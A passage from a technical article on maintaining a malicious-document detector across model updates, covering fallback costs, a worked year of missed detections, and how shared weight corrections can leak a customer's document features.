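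It is difficult to choose which questions to send back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested sending back the riskiest 10% of questions to the old language model. Of three examples discussed in the paper, only one showed a clear net gain, recovering 29.4% of the lost answers and raising overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes largely cancelled the benefit. Lower-priority alerts avoid this automatic choice, but somebody has to read them.

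### One customer's year

In this example, the TPRs come from the macro experiment and the other numbers are illustrative. A company receives one malicious document a day. On 1 April, an update to its financial software makes the tree model raise 40 false alarms a day. The company switches to the network that day and corrects it. The vendor takes five days to send a new threshold, and until then the network catches only about 28% of malicious documents.

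On 1 July the vendor releases a new tree model. It still flags some of the stored files, so the company stays with the network. The October model flags none of them.

| Period | Model in use | TPR | Malicious documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 March | Tree model | 99.65% | 0.3 |
| 1 to 5 April | Corrected network, old threshold | 28% | 3.6 |
| 6 April to 30 September | Corrected network, new threshold | 58% | 75 |
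| 1 October to 31 December | New tree model | 99.65% | 0.3 |

The company misses about 79 malicious documents in the year. If it had switched the detector off from April to September, it would have missed about 184, so the design helps a customer who would otherwise switch the detector off. But if the company had kept the tree model and handled the false alarms, it would have missed only one or two. The alarms would have taken 122 hours at one minute each. Many companies would consider that worth the time, provided their analysts still noticed the real alerts among the false ones.

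Most of the damage comes from the long wait for a suitable tree model. If the July model had passed, the company would have missed about 38 fewer documents. With monthly releases and a model that passed on 1 May, it would have missed about 15 in the whole year. Faster retraining therefore reduces both the damage from the switch and the need for it.

Running both models would turn about 78 of the missed documents into lower-priority alerts, assuming the tree model also catches everything the network does. These would be mixed with about 7,300 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 95 would be a malicious document. Reading them all would bring back the work the company wanted to avoid. The documents least like the corrected ones are less likely to come from the financial software, so analysts could read those first. However, an attacker's documents that imitated the software's output would still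 end up near the bottom of the list.

### Learning from files that stay at the site

The July model failed partly because the vendor had too few similar documents to train it on. If the company cannot send its files, the simplest way it can help is to name the program and version, so that the vendor can buy a copy and create documents with invented figures. These documents may lack the complicated macros that customers write themselves, but the company can check whether the documents set off the same alarm.

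The company can also send the vendor the feature values that the tree model uses, and the vendor could add them to its training data with the label "harmless". In the macro experiment, the model used 328 features that analysts had chosen. The company would have to check that the values reveal nothing confidential, and they would become less useful if the vendor later changed its set of features.

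Sending only the altered weights for recalibration keeps the document at the site, but after a single correction the vendor can work out its feature vector. Let d be the new weights minus the old ones, w′ − w. For a false positive corrected to a score of exactly −1,

t = w′·d and x = −d/t

In the earlier worked example, the weights changed from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to about (0.56, −0.39, −0.39). The change gives t = 4/9 and x = (1, 2, 2), which is exactly the reported file's vector. After several corrections, the vendor sees only a weighted sum of the vectors, which is harder to separate. A company with strict confidentiality rules should therefore treat the weights as information about its documents.

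With the customer's consent, the vendor can use the recovered vector to find similar documents in its own collection, check their labels and count them more heavily in the next round of training. It can also compare weight changes from different customers. If many of the changes point in nearly the same direction, those customers probably have the same problem, and the next shared model should fix it.

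Before releasing that model, the vendor can send a candidate to each site, where the software runs it on the stored files and reports only how many it flags. This would have revealed the July failure while the vendor could still retrain. Repeated tests can fit the candidates to the stored files, so each site should reserve some files for the final decision.
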